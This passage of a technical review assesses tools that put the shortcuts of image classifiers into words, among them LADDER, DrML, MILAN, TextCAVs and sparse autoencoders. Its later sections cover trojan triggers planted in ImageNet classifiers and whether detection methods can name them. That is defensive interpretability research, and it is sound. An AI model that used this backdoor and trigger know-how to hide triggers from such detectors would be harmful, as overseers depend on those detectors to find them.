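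The paper gives no recall or false-alarm rate, but one experiment provides some evidence about false alarms. The researchers took associations that the tool had found in one collection of faces with the query "person" and checked for them in a second collection. Of 15 combinations of entity and model, 14 shifted in the same direction in both collections. For one model, for example, "Asian woman" was over-represented by 19 points in the first collection and 17 in the second. Many of the other shifts were smaller in the second collection, and only 8 of the 15 would have passed the 5-point threshold again. The directions are therefore mostly reliable, but an engineer who ran the tool on another dataset would get a noticeably different list.

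Parent and colleagues' main result is an average AUROC of 0.93 for predicting, from 16 reported entities, whether an image is in the top 5% for a query. An adaptation of Domino scored lower, for instance 0.73 against 0.93 for jewellery. The prediction uses the ranking model's own similarities between each image and the entity names, so the AUROC measures how well the entities account for the ranking. Entities that are relevant to the query can also account for it. For jewellery, "ring" or "necklace" could help a great deal.

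### Testing a classifier with sentences

The captions above describe existing photographs. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for such photographs with DrML, which gives the classifier sentences instead of pictures. This works only for classifiers whose input is a vector from the joint image-text space of CLIP or a similar model.

Because of the modality gap, it isn't obvious that a classifier trained on images would make sense of texts. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that this nearly constant gap, g, is also almost at right angles to the directions in which images differ from each other. A linear classifier with weights w learns nothing about g, so w · g is about zero. For an image vector x and its caption's vector y,

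w · x = w · (y + g) = w · y + w · g ≈ w · y

and the classifier gives the same answer to both. They prove this for an idealised linear classifier. In practice, a linear classifier that marked which of 80 objects were in a scene gave the same answers for picture and caption 96% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because an untrained classifier already agreed with itself 86% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and was averaged over the objects, fell from 0.68 on pictures to 0.54 on captions.

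To look for shortcuts, the user writes a list of attributes, such as bird species and places. DrML combines them into sentences like "a photo of an albatross in a bamboo forest", runs the classifier on each, and sorts the combinations by how badly the classifier does. It also estimates each attribute's influence with the Shapley value, here the average change in the predicted probability when the attribute is added to sentences with every possible combination of the others.

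Zhang and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds and on drawn shapes. The training set for the shapes contained only orange triangles and green squares, so colour predicted shape perfectly. The table compares the score predicted from text with the accuracy on real images:

| Group | Predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
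| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
| Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The conflicting groups ranked worst in both datasets, as expected. The predictions for Waterbirds are very close. "Ocean" raised the predicted probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, while "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19.

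Based on text, the classifier seemed likely to fail on pink triangles, but it got 98.6% of the actual pictures of them right. This is therefore a false alarm, and the red triangles would be another. Zhang and colleagues instead count the pink triangles as a correctly identified weakness, because the training data contained no pink.

Across all the groups in a dataset, the text predictions correlated with real performance at 0.68 for Waterbirds, 0.72 for a set of faces and 0.79 for the shapes. These figures depend on careful wording. The correlation for faces was only 0.10 when the researchers used a single plain sentence per group and counted right and wrong answers instead of using probabilities, as the final version does. Sentences were a better substitute than pictures from an image generator, which gave correlations between 0.53 and 0.59 with 20 pictures per group.

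DrML's main weakness as a discovery tool is that it tests only attributes someone has already thought to list. The four places listed in the Waterbirds experiment are exactly the categories from which the dataset's creators took the backgrounds. DrML correctly measured how much each place mattered, which is useful, but it would have missed the shortcut if the list had contained only species and sizes. Zhang and colleagues add that textures and orientations are hard to test this way because they are hard to put into words.

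### Testing a classifier with generated pictures

UNBOX, by Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, needs neither a list nor a particular kind of classifier. It uses only the probabilities that the classifier returns, so it could examine a commercial service whose weights and training data are secret. For each class, it searches for a description that makes the classifier as confident as possible:

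1. Start with a general prompt, such as "a picture of a bird", and have an image generator draw it.
2. Show the picture to the classifier and record the probability of the target class.
3. Compare this probability with a moving average of earlier ones to see whether the prompt is getting better, and with a target value to see how far there is to go.
4. Turn both comparisons into a short instruction in words, for example to keep the direction and make small changes.
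5. Have one language model suggest changes and another rewrite the prompt, then return to the drawing step.

The program stores prompts that worked well and tests each of their words by generating a picture from that word alone. To look for shortcuts, Carnemolla and colleagues also have LLaVA write five short descriptions of every picture that gets a high probability, and rank these descriptions by frequency. A search can take up to 1,000 rounds of about 15 seconds each, or roughly four hours per class on two high-end processors.

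On Waterbirds, the most frequent descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues gave these as examples and did not measure recall. They then used the descriptions to retrain the classifier and reached 88.6% worst-group accuracy, but a gain from retraining is weak evidence that a description is right.

Both words could appear even if the classifier used no shortcut and looked only at the bird. The search would find that "duck" raises the probability of "waterbird", the image generator would draw the duck on a pond because photographs usually show ducks there, and LLaVA would write "water". Images of small songbirds would include branches for the same reason. One could separate these explanations by running UNBOX on a control classifier trained on birds with random backgrounds and checking whether "water" disappears. Carnemolla and colleagues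 report no such control.

Another test would keep the bird fixed. If the generator drew the same duck on a pond and on a lawn, a difference in probability would be evidence that the model relies on the water. UNBOX already has everything it needs to run this test, but its search changes the bird and the setting together.

Most of the paper's other measurements concern how well the descriptions match the class. For 30 ImageNet classes, the descriptions' similarity to the true class name was 0.64 with one network and 0.49 with another, against 0.03 for random words. These figures don't measure shortcut discovery, and a tool that found more shortcuts might score lower. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that low similarity may reflect a real bias in the model. They found, for example, that water, waves and sea animals often triggered the class "snorkel". But if a high score counts as success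 and a low score may count as a discovered bias, the measure can't show that the tool has failed.

The search also depends on cues that change smoothly as the prompt's wording changes. For howler monkeys, which ImageNet usually shows in dense foliage, small changes to the prompt hardly affected the probability, and the search did not converge.

### Hypotheses from a language model

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, give the language model a larger part. It reads sentences associated with the classifier's successes and proposes what the classifier might be relying on. The procedure for one class is:

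1. Learn a function that maps the classifier's internal representation of an image into CLIP's space.
2. Average the mapped vectors of the correctly classified images and of the misclassified ones, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. From a collection of captions or medical reports, retrieve the sentences closest to this difference, 200 for photographs and 100 for medical images.
4. Have GPT-4o read the sentences, without any images, and list attributes that the classifier may depend on, with several test sentences for each.
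5. For each attribute, find the images that fit its test sentences poorly. If their error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class, report the attribute.

LADDER subtracts errors from successes, so it outputs the cue itself. For waterbirds it outputs "ocean", "boat" and "lake", whereas Bias-to-Text outputs "forest", from which the reader has to infer the opposite.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on three sets of photographs and three of medical images, and report that it found the known cue in every one. This is encouraging, but six datasets is a small number, and all six cues were already known from earlier work. Among patients with a collapsed lung, the classifier was right for about 98% of those that LADDER assigned to the chest-tube group and 31% of the rest. The cue in the mammograms was calcification, an awkward choice of shortcut because calcium deposits can be a real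 sign of breast cancer. The main score for discovery is precision at 10, which does not depend on the names. LADDER beat Domino and FACTS on this score, by about 50% on medical images.

LADDER also reports attributes that nobody planted. In Waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% for waterbirds that LADDER classed as flying and 68.6% for the others. Flying birds may be easier to recognise, they may more often belong to certain species, or the classifier may use the pose. We can't tell which explanation is right from the accuracy gap without testing edited images.

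The check in the last step is also less independent than it looks. LADDER picks sentences that lie in the direction separating successes from errors, then sorts the images along much the same direction. The images at the low end will therefore contain more errors almost regardless of what the sentences describe. Suppose the direction mainly reflects how typical a waterbird looks, and the closest captions happen to mention flying. The "not flying" images would then have low accuracy even if flying made no difference. A better check would be to have a person label the images for flying without seeing the classifier's answers.

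Metadata allows such a check because the attribute values are already recorded. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the patient and scanner records of a mammogram collection, then tested its hypotheses against the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding pixel brightness. An image captioner would be unlikely to mention a patient's age or the pixel encoding.

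Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER found similar attributes, such as "ocean" and "bamboo forest", in classifiers with different architectures and pretraining. They infer that the classifiers all learn the same bias, which earlier work also suggests. But a tool that ignored the classifier and described only the dataset would also produce similar attributes each time. Testing LADDER on a classifier that doesn't use the background would distinguish between these explanations.

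### Could the language model have guessed?

Waterbirds has been public since 2019, and hundreds of web pages explain that classifiers trained on it rely on the background. A recent language model was very probably trained on some of those pages. If it proposes "water background" when asked about errors on waterbirds, it may be repeating what they say. The same applies to the links between blond hair and gender, and between chest tubes and collapsed lungs.

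How serious this is depends on what the language model does in each tool. Bias-to-Text uses no language-model guesses, so "bamboo" can appear in its output only if it appeared in the captions. In SPELUNKA, the language model only extracts terms from captions. DrML has a different form of the problem, because the person who writes the list may know the benchmark.

In LADDER, the evidence is mostly in the retrieved sentences. All five sentences that Ghosh and colleagues show for landbirds mention a bamboo forest, so a program that counted words would have found it without any knowledge of Waterbirds. But three of the five also mention a branch. A model that has memorized the benchmark could favor the forest over the branch because of that, and its choice would look like good reasoning from the sentences.

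A language model's general knowledge is harder to exclude from a test than its memory of a benchmark. One can rename a dataset or build a new one, but the model will still associate ducks with water and collapsed lungs with chest tubes. Planted cues that match common sense are therefore poor tests of these tools, and arbitrary cues are better.

Ghosh and colleagues ran such a test with drawn pictures in which a yellow box was always to the left of a red one in one class, while the boxes could be anywhere in the other. The classifier did badly on test pictures without this arrangement, and LADDER correctly identified the relative position of the boxes as the cue. A language model could not have learned this cue from earlier papers, but the captions described the layout, so GPT-4o only had to find a pattern in text. If the captions had said only "a yellow box and a red box", no language model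 could have recovered the cue from them.

The greyscale televisions and the coloured shapes are also too arbitrary for the tools to have recited them from the literature. However, the experimenters did not plant CLIP's bias against greyscale televisions, and in DrML the user supplied the colours. Together, the three tests show that language-based tools can identify cues that are not in the literature when the text already contains the right words. They provide much less evidence about whether the tools would come up with those words themselves.

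These experiments used modest models, and stronger ones would change this balance. Parent and colleagues used BLIP, a small captioner from 2022, and got similar term frequencies with LLaVA and with Qwen3-VL-8B, a compact model from 2025. In LADDER, replacing BLIP's captions with GPT-4o's raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.4% to 93.1%. Captions from better models should include more cues, so current multimodal models may avoid failures caused by missing detail. Prior knowledge is likely to become a bigger problem, because newer models have been trained on more text about the benchmarks.

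One easy way to measure its effect is to give the language model only the task, "tell waterbirds from landbirds", and count how many of the known cues it lists. Ghosh and colleagues criticise an earlier tool, HiBug, for asking a language model for likely biases without any text from the data, which they say produces superficial answers. The same procedure would make a useful baseline, since a discovery tool should get credit only for cues beyond those the language model lists from the task alone.

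Another test is to reverse the correlation. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared in forests, a tool that analyzes the classifier should report "forest" as the cue for waterbirds, while one that relies on common-sense associations would still report "water".

Shuffling takes even less work, because it needs no new model. One reassigns the same number of errors to random images of the class and runs the tool again. Any shortcut it then reports is a false alarm. For Bias-to-Text, suppose the similarities between a keyword and single images have a standard deviation of 2 on the published scale, and the class has 16 errors and many correct answers. The score then has a standard deviation of about 2/√16 = 0.5 by chance, so a meaningless keyword has roughly a 2% chance of passing the cut-off of 1.0. With 20 keywords, that is about one false alarm every two runs. The true rate would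 be higher, because the keywords come from the captions of the same 16 images.

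## Text labels for neurons and internal features

Bias-to-Text and LADDER start from the images a classifier gets right or wrong. Other tools label parts of the model itself, such as single neurons or directions in its activations.

### How a neuron gets its label

MILAN, the tool from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, writes its own description of each neuron:

1. Run many images through the network, keep the 15 that activate the neuron most strongly, and mark the regions where it is active.
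2. Have a captioning model generate 50 candidate descriptions of what the marked regions have in common.
3. Choose the description d with the highest value of log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d).

E is the set of marked regions, p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe them as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. The second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "dog noses" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. "Dog noses" scores higher, at −1.14 against −1.70, although "animals" fits the regions slightly better.

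Both probabilities come from models trained on about 60,000 descriptions that crowdworkers wrote for 20,000 neurons. This training lets MILAN describe positions and relations, such as the top edges of horizontal objects, but it does badly on things missing from its training data, such as brass instruments, which it called "noodle dishes".

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels each neuron with a word from a vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It uses CLIP to score how well each word fits each image in a collection. It then picks the word that best fits the 100 images that activate the neuron most, with a correction for words that fit most neurons. The method needs no training and labels five layers of a network in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN.

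Labels for a classifier's output neurons can be checked against a known answer, because each neuron stands for a class. CLIP-Dissect picked the right name for 95% of ImageNet's output neurons when its vocabulary consisted of the 1,000 class names. Labels for hidden neurons are harder to check. Two evaluators gave the labels of 500 hidden neurons an average score of 0.655, where 1 means a good match and 0.5 a partial one. In a larger study, crowdworkers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5, but they also rated randomly chosen words 2.61, so they were rather lenient.

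These ratings cover only the ten images that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng also found that the labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but were often only loosely related to images from the top 1% and 5%.

Some of CLIP-Dissect's mistakes matter for finding shortcuts. It labelled one neuron "underwater" when the neuron probably detects blue, and another "zebra" when it probably detects stripes. It also completely missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. Oikarinen and Weng did not test the tool on planted shortcuts.

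### MILAN and the class names in the corner

The MILAN paper tested the method on a planted shortcut. The training set contained 1,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, and half of the images had the correct class name written in the top left corner. After a network was trained on this set, MILAN labeled 1,024 of its units. In the adversarial test set, every image carried a random class name, which was usually wrong.

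The labels of 300 units contained "text", "word" or "letter". The experimenters removed these units one after another, starting with those whose removal reduced accuracy the least on validation images, which resembled the training data.

| Test images | Units removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-spurious images | none | 69.9% |
| Random class names | none | 58.8% |
| Random class names | 8 text units | 61.9% |
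| Random class names | 13 text units | 63.7% |

The first two rows describe the same network, so the 11.1-point difference is good evidence that wrong class names mislead it. Removing 13 text units recovered 4.9 points, or 44% of the loss. But the experimenters needed the adversarial images to find that 13 was the best number. When they used only the validation images to decide when to stop, they removed 8 units and recovered 3.1 points.

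Removing units in the same order but ignoring their labels gained less than one point, so the labels did help select the right units. The order may even have weakened the result. Any class name present in a validation image is correct, so removing the units that use it most should reduce accuracy the most, which would put those units last in the order.

The experimenters searched for "text" because they had planted text. The test therefore shows that MILAN can locate units for a cue someone already suspects, which is easier than discovering the cue. A person reading all 1,024 labels might well have noticed that 29% of them mentioned text, but the experiment didn't test this.

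The number 300 is also hard to interpret without a control model, because networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs have text units too. Oikarinen and Weng found one in an early layer of such a network. Another experiment with MILAN suggests that a control model could have many. MILAN identified 213 units selective for human faces in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, and still identified 142 in networks trained on a version with all faces blurred. If text units followed the same pattern, a network that had never seen the planted class names would have about 200 of them.

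### A correct label on a feature that does nothing

A feature affects the output only if the later layers use it. In the last layer of most classifiers, the score of a class is a weighted sum of the feature activations. Suppose a feature correctly labelled "water" has an activation of 3 for photographs of lakes and 0 for photographs of forests. A lake photograph then adds 3 to the "waterbird" score if the feature's weight for that class is 1, but only 0.06 if the weight is 0.02, even though the label is the same.

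A feature can also affect predictions when its label is wrong. If the feature labelled "underwater" really detects blue, removing it may change many predictions. This would show that the feature matters, but an engineer misled by the label might still collect photographs of fish instead of blue objects. To test the label, the engineer has to change the cue in the image.

### TextCAVs turns a phrase into a direction

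Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, start with a phrase and measure how strongly a class score responds to it. They train a linear map h from CLIP's space to the classifier's own feature space, using images that they pass through both networks. A second map in the opposite direction helps them check that phrases keep their meaning when converted there and back. With t for the phrase's CLIP vector and w for the classifier's weights for a class,

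sensitivity = w · h(t)

TextCAVs scores a phrase by how fast the class score rises as the features move in the phrase's direction. Unlike TCAV, it needs no example images, so a user can rank thousands of phrases at once.

To test text-guided discovery of spurious correlations, Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier on chest X-rays in which every patient with atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, also had a support device such as a tube or pacemaker. They did this by removing the patients who had atelectasis but no device. They also trained a standard classifier on the full data. For each classifier, they ranked 5,000 sentences from doctors' reports by their sensitivity for atelectasis and sorted the top 50 into categories by hand.

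| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Sentences related to atelectasis | 28 | 2 |
| AUC on the ordinary test set | 0.73 | 0.68 |

(The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it.)

This is a much better test of discovery than MILAN's, because it includes a control model and the sentences about devices rose to the top without anyone searching for them. The change was also concentrated where it should have been, since the number of relevant sentences in the top 50 fell by at most five for each of the other four labels. The 13 device sentences for the standard model may not all be false alarms, because that model may have learned a weaker version of the same shortcut from the original data.

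A high sensitivity describes what would happen if the features moved in a certain direction. Real tubes may move them in a slightly different direction, so a high sensitivity still doesn't prove reliance. Nicolson and colleagues list the conversion between the two spaces as one possible reason why irrelevant sentences appear near the top.

### Naming secret triggers

TextCAVs was also entered in the competition described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which used an image classifier with 16 planted trojans, each set off by its own trigger. The organisers kept four of the triggers secret from the entrants: a spoon for "lawn mower", a carrot for "drum", a chair for "coho salmon" and a potted plant for "punching bag".

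TextCAVs identified all four triggers, as did a rival method that generates pictures of likely triggers. The other three entries identified one, three and three. The triggers were fairly weak, changing the prediction to the target class in only 18% to 40% of cases, and no common-sense association links coho salmon to chairs.

However, four triggers are a small sample, since a tool that finds half of all such triggers would still find all four in one of 16 attempts on average. The rules also allowed any means, so an expert could test ideas and discard implausible words. Casper and colleagues conclude that triggers that are visual styles remain hard to find with any of the methods.

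TextCAVs has an automated version that replaces the expert with a second network. It computes each word's sensitivity in the trojaned network, subtracts the word's sensitivity in an ordinary pretrained network, and ranks the words by the difference. This removes words that are normally related to the class, such as "seagull" for albatross. The method works for trojans because clean networks are easy to obtain, but an engineer looking for a natural shortcut rarely has a network without it. If both networks were trained on photographs of hummingbirds at feeders, the subtraction would remove "bird feeder" from the list.

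### Sparse autoencoders and planted texts

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no single label can be right. MILAN's experimenters found one for dog faces and cupcakes. A *sparse autoencoder* splits a layer's activations into a much larger number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For an activation vector x, it computes

a = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂a + b₂

where σ is a function that sets most entries of a to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ stays close to x while few features are active. Each feature then tends to stand for one recognisable thing, and a language model can label it from examples.

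Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use such features to search collections of text for unexpected correlations. They run each document through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and record which of about 61,500 labelled features are active anywhere in it. For each pair of features i and j, they compute

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

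where p is the share of documents that contain the feature or the pair. The score is 1 if the features only ever appear together and 0 if they are independent. The researchers keep pairs with a high score whose labels have little similarity in meaning, which excludes pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

Researchers planted odd combinations in 10 generated texts and added them to 990 ordinary ones. Some of the planted texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, some discussed baseball rules in slang, and some expressed conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The autoencoder method recovered the planted correlations. As a baseline, the researchers gave the texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations. The model found the planted ones only in some runs, depending on the order of the texts. The researchers also tested the autoencoder method on a collection of 10,000 texts.

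The comparison gives the autoencoder method an advantage. The language model could give only ten answers for the whole collection, and many of those might describe real correlations that nobody planted. The autoencoder method could return every pair above its cut-offs, and the researchers then highlighted the pairs that matched the planted combinations. They acknowledge that a user has to sort through the pairs by hand. They also mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, so a current language model might do better.

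The method also works best when both features are rare elsewhere. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian and all 10 contain emojis. The NPMI is 1 if no other texts contain emojis, 0.70 if 30 others do, and 0.50 if 90 others do. The last value is below the cut-off of 0.6 that the researchers used on real collections. A planted cue that is common in the background data could therefore go unreported even if it appears in every Croatian text.

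So far this only tests whether correlations in data can be found, since Llama processes the texts but no model has been trained on them. Jiang and colleagues also found a correlation they had not planted. In 10,000 examples used to train the language model Tulu-3, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the questions were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because answers to mathematics problems often ended with "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline missed this correlation.

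The researchers then wrote new questions and gave them to Tulu-3. The model produced the sentence, especially when a question had several parts and involved a character. It also produced it for some programming questions, although the pattern came from mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base but different training, never produced it. This sequence shows both the correlation in the data and its effect on the model, which the test with planted texts could not do.

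### ConceptScope examines the dataset

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's activations on images, and GPT-4o writes a label for each feature. ConceptScope then separates the features that define a class from those that merely accompany it by hiding the image region where a feature is active and measuring how much CLIP's confidence in the class name falls. It also keeps only that region and measures how much confidence remains.

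In a made-up example, CLIP's confidence in "sea turtle" is 0.30 for the whole image, 0.20 without the turtle's shell and 0.27 for the shell alone. The shell's score is the average of 0.30/0.20 and 0.27/0.30, which is 1.2. If the confidence is 0.29 without the beach and 0.21 for the beach alone, the beach scores about 0.87. ConceptScope treats features with high scores for a class as part of that class. It reports the other features as biases if they are unusually active in the class. In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach.

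The result depends on which cues CLIP itself uses to recognise objects. If CLIP had learned to recognise sea turtles by the beach, hiding the beach would lower its confidence sharply, and the tool could wrongly label the shortcut as part of the animal.

Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on data with planted correlations. ConceptScope takes each bias it has found in the training data and retrieves the ten test images of a class in which that bias is most active. Its precision at 10 was 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA and between 73% and 74% on the three versions of NICO++. ViG-Bias, the best of the tools that analyse a classifier's errors, reached 60% to 67% on NICO++. ConceptScope doesn't analyse a classifier, so its score can't be used to tell whether a classifier relies on these biases. The score also doesn't take GPT-4o's labels into account.

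This design can find a bias even when the test set contains no conflicting images. It may also pick up cues that captions leave out. In a separate test on the Waterbirds backgrounds, the best-matching features had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.57 for captions from LLaVA-NeXT. However, Choi and Lim used annotated images to choose the feature for each background. The result shows that the autoencoder has a feature for the cue, but a user without annotations would have to find it among thousands.

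### Concept circuits

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) also traces how features in one layer feed those in later layers. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the output of later layers from features in earlier ones. The transcoder's weights form a graph of features, which the paper calls a concept circuit.

To check that strong connections matter, they took the ten most important features for each of 50 ImageNet classes and replaced their activations with average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.22, while doing the same to random features did not lower it. A standard ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.44, while replacing random features lowered it to 0.66.

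Their search for shortcuts looks for features that are strongly connected to a class but rarely active in images of it. In an ImageNet classifier, it found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Nobody had planted these cues. They agree with earlier findings, which is encouraging, but two examples don't establish a discovery rate or a false-alarm rate. Also, people supplied the words after looking at the images that activated each feature.

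The rule could miss a shortcut like the one in Waterbirds. Water appears with 95% of the waterbirds in the training set, so a water feature would be strongly connected and often active, and the method would classify it as a legitimate cause. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by counting how often features occur together in images from three collections. This approach helps only if the cue is less common in the combined collection than in the training data.

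They used Waterbirds to test removing a shortcut. They compared the features active in training images with land backgrounds to those active in images with water backgrounds, kept the features common to both, and replaced the rest with average values. The experimenters supplied the two backgrounds, so this does not test discovery. SpLiCE, an earlier method, removes concepts that a person has picked, such as "bamboo".

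| Features removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random features | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| SpLiCE's concepts | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Concept-circuit features | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The 23-point gain for waterbirds on land shows that the removed features affect the output. It is weaker evidence that they represent the background, because the gain could also occur if the classifier had become more likely to answer "waterbird" for any image. Removing random features made it more likely to answer "landbird", so removal can cause this kind of shift. Accuracy for landbirds on water would help distinguish the two explanations, because it should rise if the classifier now ignores the background and fall if it answers "waterbird" more often for every image.

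## Why some backgrounds, watermarks and triggers go unnamed

A tool can put a cue into words only if three conditions hold:

1. The encoder or captioner registers the cue, so that images with it get different vectors or captions from images without it.
2. The candidate vocabulary contains a phrase that fits the cue. For a captioner, the vocabulary is whatever it tends to write.
3. That phrase outranks descriptions of the main object and of anything else the images share.

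Suppose a shop prints a faint heron logo on its photographs of teapots, and a classifier trained on them learns to predict "teapot" whenever it detects the logo. In the test set, it classifies vases with the logo as teapots. A tool that compares these vases with the other vases should output "heron logo".

If the encoder doesn't detect the logo, the tool can find only incidental differences between the two sets of vases. If the shop photographs everything on a white tablecloth, for example, the tool outputs "white tablecloth". If the encoder detects a bird but the vocabulary covers only crockery, the output could be "bird-patterned porcelain". An engineer might then test vases with painted birds, find that the classifier handles them well, and dismiss the report.

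The third condition can fail even if the right phrase is on the list. With made-up CLIP similarities:

| Phrase | Vases with the logo | Other vases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ceramic vase" | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| "heron logo" | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| "narrow-necked vase" | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

A tool that ranks phrases by similarity alone outputs "ceramic vase". Subtracting the similarity to the other vases almost eliminates that phrase, but "narrow-necked vase" still ranks first because the shop happens to sell narrow vases.

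These wrong answers all sound reasonable, and a benchmark that only marks them wrong doesn't show which condition failed. With a planted cue, researchers can find out by adding the logo to clean images to see whether the vectors shift in a consistent direction, then adding "heron logo" to the vocabulary and looking at its rank.

### Patches, objects and styles in one network

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared three types of cue in the same ImageNet classifier. It contained twelve trojans, four of each type:

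| Type | Triggers | How often the trigger produced the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style that changes the whole picture | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Natural object in the scene | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

The researchers tested nine methods that generate or select pictures likely to set off a trojan. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The best method led people to the right answer 49% of the time, according to the later competition report by Casper and colleagues. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it.

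None of the methods worked for styles in general. The styles changed the network's predictions far more often than the natural objects did, so weak reliance on them can't explain the failure. Several of the methods produce a small patch, which is a poor way to show a change to the whole picture. The competition report also suggests that style triggers may be too hard for people to recognise.

The comparison between natural objects and the other two types is harder to interpret because the answer options also differed: they were words for objects but reference pictures for patches and styles. In both formats, the right answer was always among eight options. Domino has to pick a phrase from about 10,000, so these percentages probably overstate how often someone would name the trigger without a list.

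Casper and colleagues also had CLIP answer the questions, but people did better than CLIP. In another small experiment, they tried to automate the naming completely. They took five sets of ten image patches, where the patches in each set fooled a classifier in the same way. The captioning model BLIP described each patch, and ChatGPT summarised what the captions had in common.

| What the patches showed | Mistake they caused | Automatic summary |
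|---|---|---|
| Cats | envelope taken for a carton | correct |
| Young children | tandem bicycle taken for a tricycle | correct |
| Black-and-white birds | taken for a killer whale | named objects, missed key qualities |
| Red or orange cars | taken for a fiddler crab | named objects, missed key qualities |
| Parallel lines | taken for a spatula | found no common theme |

The summaries were right when the cue was a kind of object but failed when it was a colour or a pattern. "Car" correctly describes the patches but describes the cue poorly, since most cars don't look like crabs. Five illustrative sets are too few to estimate a recovery rate. A current captioner would probably mention that a car is red, but the summary would still have to keep the word "red".

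Competition entrants tried to help people identify the same twelve triggers. Together, the two studies found several methods that helped people identify all the patches and natural objects, but styles remained difficult. The four additional secret triggers were all natural objects, so TextCAVs' success in naming them doesn't show whether it can name styles.

The five entries' guesses for the secret triggers show how naming can go wrong:

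| Trigger | Target class | Entries that named it | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | lawn mower | 5 | none |
| Chair | coho salmon | 4 | "white dog" |
| Carrot | drum | 3 | "barrel", "basket" |
| Potted plant | punching bag | 3 | "boxing gloves", "Christmas tree" |

The guesses "barrel" and "boxing gloves" probably describe the target class, which is a failure of the third condition, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. "Christmas tree" looks more like a failure to find the right phrase for a potted plant.

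Tagade and Rumbelow ran into the third problem while developing their entry. When they generated pictures that maximised the target class's score, the ordinary features of the class tended to obscure the trigger. They changed the objective, but their results still showed this tendency. Other entries penalised pictures that resembled the target class.

Four entries named the chair, which had the weakest effect on the network, while only three named the potted plant, which had the strongest. This could be chance with so few triggers, but again a stronger effect did not make a cue easier to name.

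### How the types of cue compare

The trojan studies don't cover every type of cue. The other results come from tools with different tasks and measures, so they can't be turned into a ranking, but they do suggest which condition is most likely to fail:

| Cue | Condition most at risk | What tests have found |
|---|---|---|
| Scene background | 3: words for the object may rank higher | All five captioners in the Bias-to-Text comparison wrote "forest", "bamboo" and "beach" |
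| Co-occurring object | 3: words for the class may rank higher | Entries in the competition named between one and four of the four secret objects |
| Readable text | 3: the caption may describe only the object | MILAN labelled many units as text detectors after experimenters had written class names on the images |
| Faint or foreign-script watermark | 1: the captioner may ignore it | The watermark studies below measure classifiers' reactions, not naming |
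| Colour or texture | 2: the tool may name an object with that colour or texture | SPELUNKA named greyscale, but CLIP-Dissect wrote "underwater" for blue and "zebra" for stripes |
| Position | 1: captions may omit the layout | LADDER named the arrangement of two boxes that the captions had described, while all four tools tested on SpotCheck did worse when position mattered |
| Meaningless patch | 2: no everyday phrase fits | Casper and colleagues used only triggers that people could recognise |

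Backgrounds are easier to identify because they fill much of the picture and have common names. The best description of a meaningless patch might be "small coloured square in the corner", and a picture of the patch would be more useful than any phrase.

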